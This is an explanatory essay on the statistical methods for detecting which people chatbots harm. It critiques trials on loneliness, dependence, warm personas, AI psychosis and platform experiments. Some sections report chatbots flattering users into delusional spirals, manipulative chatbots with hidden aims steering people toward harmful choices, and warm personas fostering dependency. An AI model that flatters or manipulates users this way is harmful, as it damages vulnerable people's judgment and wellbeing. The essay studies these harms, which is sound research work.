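When nobody knows which traits matter, researchers can let an algorithm search for them. A causal forest, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey developed in the 2010s, consists of thousands of decision trees, each grown on a random part of the sample. Each tree splits participants by characteristics recorded before the chat, such as age or loneliness, and at each step chooses the split that makes the estimated effects in the two resulting groups differ most. Half of the tree's data determines the splits and the other half is used to estimate the effect in each final group, so a chance difference that shaped the groups can't also inflate their estimates. The forest averages the trees to predict an effect for every person.

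The researchers then need people whose data the forest has not used. They rank these people by predicted effect and check whether the chat moved the top 10% further than the rest. Without separate data, they would probably find a susceptible group that doesn't exist. Even if the chat in the example trial affects everyone equally, when the researchers split the sample in half by each of 20 unrelated traits, the largest of the 20 differences in estimated effect will typically be about 4.5 points.

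Holding data back for testing reduces power. If half of the participants are held back, the smallest detectable difference for the top 10% rises from 10 points to about 14, or from 6 to 8.5 with a first rating. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost power. Like the questionnaire, the forest will also rank people imperfectly, which shrinks the difference to be detected. If the true differences are only a few points, the forest may rank people mostly by noise, so a null result in the test data doesn't show that everyone responds alike. The forest also can't identify lonely people if the trial didn't ask about loneliness.

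### Measuring the same person many times

An ordinary trial can't reveal one person's effect because she has only one of the two chats. If the outcome resets between sessions, she can have both. In a repeated crossover trial, a computer picks at random each day which of two chatbots she uses, and she rates her mood afterwards. The difference between her two average ratings estimates her own effect, with this standard error:

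*standard error of one person's effect = s × √(2 ÷ k)*

Here s is the day-to-day standard deviation of her ratings, and k is the number of sessions with each chatbot. If s is 15 points on a 0-to-100 scale, ten sessions with each chatbot give a standard error of 6.7 points, which gives an 85% chance of detecting a 20-point effect on a single person. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 140 sessions with each chatbot.

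Testing people one at a time would also produce about 50 false alarms among 1,000 people with no effect. Establishing that effects vary takes far less data than identifying who is affected. The variance of the estimated effects is the variance of the true effects plus the square of the standard error. If everyone has the same effect, the variance of the estimates is 45. If one chatbot lowers the mood of 5% of people by 20 points and everyone else's by 1, it is 62. By a rough calculation, 200 people with 20 sessions each would be enough to tell these cases apart, although the trial would identify only some of the susceptible people with confidence.

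The design fails when the effect of one session carries over to the next, as persuasion does. Using a new issue in each session avoids this, but differences between issues then add noise. Loneliness and dependence are even harder to study this way because they build up over weeks and would not fade before the trial ended, so each person usually has to stay with one version.

### Do chatbots affect vulnerable users more?

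*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of loneliness and dependence. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. A revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions.

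The first version reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. That analysis adjusted for how long people talked, which the assignment had changed. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text, so six minutes a day was ordinary use in the voice group but heavy use in the text group. If lonely people talk more, the adjustment compares ordinary voice users with unusually lonely text users, which makes the voice look beneficial. Adjusting only for things measured before assignment avoids this problem.

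The finding about heavy use is a correlation, as OpenAI itself says. People who chose to talk more ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. The associations were small: for each standard deviation of extra daily use, loneliness was 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, and dependence was 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, but people who had a bad month may also have turned to the chatbot more, and adjusting for starting scores can't correct for that. Researchers could test the causal claim by randomly assigning daily time limits. They would also need heavier users, since the average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28 minutes.

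The results for vulnerable people compare outcomes between different kinds of people. Those with a stronger tendency towards attachment ended up lonelier, and those who had used companion chatbots before ended up more dependent. But strongly attached people might have become lonelier over those four weeks without ChatGPT, and the study had no group without a chatbot to check this. The results also leave out 61% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row, so the results would not include a person who became distressed and stopped.

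In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) predicted that vulnerable people would report larger social impacts from using a companion chatbot. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, they found no significant difference in loneliness or social health between the chatbot and word-game groups. They then classified 31 of the 78 chatbot users as vulnerable, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The social impacts these users reported did not differ significantly from those reported by the other 47 (P = 0.40).

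With groups of 31 and 47, a comparison has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 0.65 standard deviations. That is more than three times the effect of flattery on social satisfaction in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, so the result rules out little.

The test also relied on participants' ratings of how helpful or harmful the chatbot had been for their relationships, not on a comparison of randomized groups. To answer, participants had to guess what their lives would have been like without it. The researchers then ignored the direction of each answer and analyzed only its distance from neutral. If the chatbot had harmed every vulnerable person and helped everyone else by the same amount, the two groups would have had equal scores. A proper test would calculate the difference in loneliness between the Replika and word-game groups among vulnerable people, then subtract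 the same difference among the others. If the word-game group had a similar mix of people, that test could detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, though adjusting for initial loneliness would let it detect smaller ones.

Guingrich and Graziano are more concerned that people who wanted more social contact on the first day tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that people who saw it that way reported larger impacts on their social lives. But the impacts they reported were mostly more positive. People also rated the chatbot's humanlikeness after they had started using it, so those ratings can't serve as a moderator. Someone who enjoys the conversations may give generous ratings for both humanlikeness and social impact.

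### Attachment in a larger trial

The largest of these trials varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* adjusted the internal activity of an open model to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and personal, and assigned each participant in its four-week trial to one version. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones increased sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6.0 points and interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points, on scales from 0 to 100.

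The estimated effect on average emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is a precise null result for the average, but it is also consistent with a chatbot lowering the emotional health of 4% of people by a full standard deviation and leaving everyone else unaffected.

The researchers therefore looked at how each participant's ratings changed over time. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these people came to like the AI less but feel sadder about parting from it. About a quarter of people would fit that description if chance alone determined whether each of the two ratings rose or fell, so the 23% can't be read as the share who became dependent.

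Comparing the randomized groups avoids this problem, since noise affects both alike. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person fitted the dependency pattern. The one-sided P value was 0.025, equivalent to 0.05 in the usual two-sided test, so the interval for the increase runs from about 0 to 9 percentage points. When the researchers compared warm versions used for emotional topics with cold versions used for politics, they found one more person for every 11, with stronger evidence (P = 0.002). This is the best evidence so far that such a chatbot pushes some people into a worrying pattern. It doesn't show which people, because some of those who fitted the pattern with a warm version would also have done so with a cold one.

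### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them has a psychotic episode. If the true risk is r, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives a simple upper 95% limit:

*highest risk compatible with no cases = 3 ÷ n*

If a trial of 1,000 people finds no cases of a harm, the upper limit on the harm's rate is 0.3%, or 1 in 333. The trial can't exclude a harm to 1 person in 500, because a harm that common would still have a 13.5% chance of producing no cases. Excluding it would take 1,500 people, and excluding a harm to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000.

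Only people who received the AI being studied count towards n. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, participants could press a button to report harm, and the researchers say that people used it only for technical problems. With 1,996 people treated, the upper limit on the rate of harms serious enough to report is about 1 in 665. But only about 400 of them discussed emotional topics with a warmer version, and for that group the limit is about 1 in 133.

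Medical records cover many more people than most trials do. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at a US medical center. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700. At that rate, a trial would need about 23,000 such patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case. The real rate could be higher, because clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

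Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of the illness may be especially vulnerable. That would help researchers choose whom to study, but the difference could have other explanations. Clinicians may ask new patients more questions about what preceded the episode, and someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking with a chatbot at all hours because of the illness. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and they acknowledge that their design can't establish causation.

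### What usage data can and can't show

Companies can count signs of distress among all their users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites platform data in which 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. It also finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Both can be true because some people have such crises whether or not they use a chatbot. The report adds that vulnerable people may use AI more heavily. If they do, heavy users would have more crises even if chatbots were harmless.

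Collections of harmful cases have a similar limit because they leave out people who weren't harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who had been through a delusional spiral, and 81% of their chats were with GPT-4o. Without knowing how much unharmed people used GPT-4o, readers can't tell whether it was riskier than other models or just more popular. The logs are more useful for finding chatbot behavior to test, such as constant agreement.

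Simulations can suggest who might be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) notes that a support project has documented almost 300 cases of such spiraling, and simulates a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally. How often this user spirals depends on how much the chatbot flatters them. If real people resemble the model, a trial that looks only for gullible or previously ill participants could miss others at risk. But the model shows only that people could spiral without reasoning badly, and no experiment on people prone to delusions has yet measured how much their illness adds to the risk.

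Besides counting, platforms can randomize a feature among their users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, did this with 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot service based in Singapore. For 18 days, about half got a warm, engaging persona and the rest a neutral one. The warm persona increased the number of exchanges by 24%. Nobody paid the users to take part or told them how long to talk, so the experiment measured ordinary use.

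The researchers classified users by their opening message, which is a valid moderator because users wrote it before seeing either persona. In the first session, the warm persona increased exchanges by 16% both among people who came to socialize and among those who came to explore a topic, with no significant effect among people who wanted a task done. It later increased return sessions by 49% among people whose opening purpose was social and by 12% among those who opened with a task. This suggests that the warm persona has the largest effect on return visits among people who come for company, but confirming this would require a direct test of the difference. The outcomes also measure only use, and someone who returns more often may be dependent or may find the service helpful.

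A very large platform could randomize such a feature and count crises. If 0.07% of users show signs of a crisis with the neutral persona, detecting a doubling would take about 34,000 people per condition. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 2.4 million per condition, which only the biggest companies could manage. Even then, the count might rise without anyone becoming more ill, because a warm chatbot might lead people to disclose symptoms they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Linking the experiment to surveys or medical records would help if users consented, but those who consent may again differ from those who don't.

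### The people whom researchers leave out

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested chatbots with hidden harmful aims on 233 people. To protect participants, they excluded anyone whose physical or mental health made them vulnerable to distress, and used invented scenarios instead of real decisions. In the emotional scenarios, 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option with a manipulative chatbot, compared with 13% with a neutral one. Lower self-esteem was associated with harmful shifts in the financial scenarios (P = 0.03). If that link is real, the screening probably excluded some of the people whom manipulation would have affected most.

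Screening also means that a null result applies only to people like those admitted to the trial. Suppose 2% of the public are vulnerable, and a chatbot seriously harms one in 20 of them and nobody else. The risk to the public is 1 in 1,000. A trial that screens out all the vulnerable people will find no cases however many participants it has, and if it is large enough, the 3/n limit will fall far below the true risk.

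A trial can include people at high risk by testing a change that should protect them. A company that plans to make its chatbot less flattering, or to have it suggest a break after an hour, can first introduce the change for a random half of its existing users. Nobody gets a more dangerous product than before, and the sample includes the people who already use it most. The company would still need a rule for ending the comparison early if the protected group did clearly better. The trial measures how much harm the change prevents among current users, so it would miss anyone who had already become too ill to keep using the chatbot.
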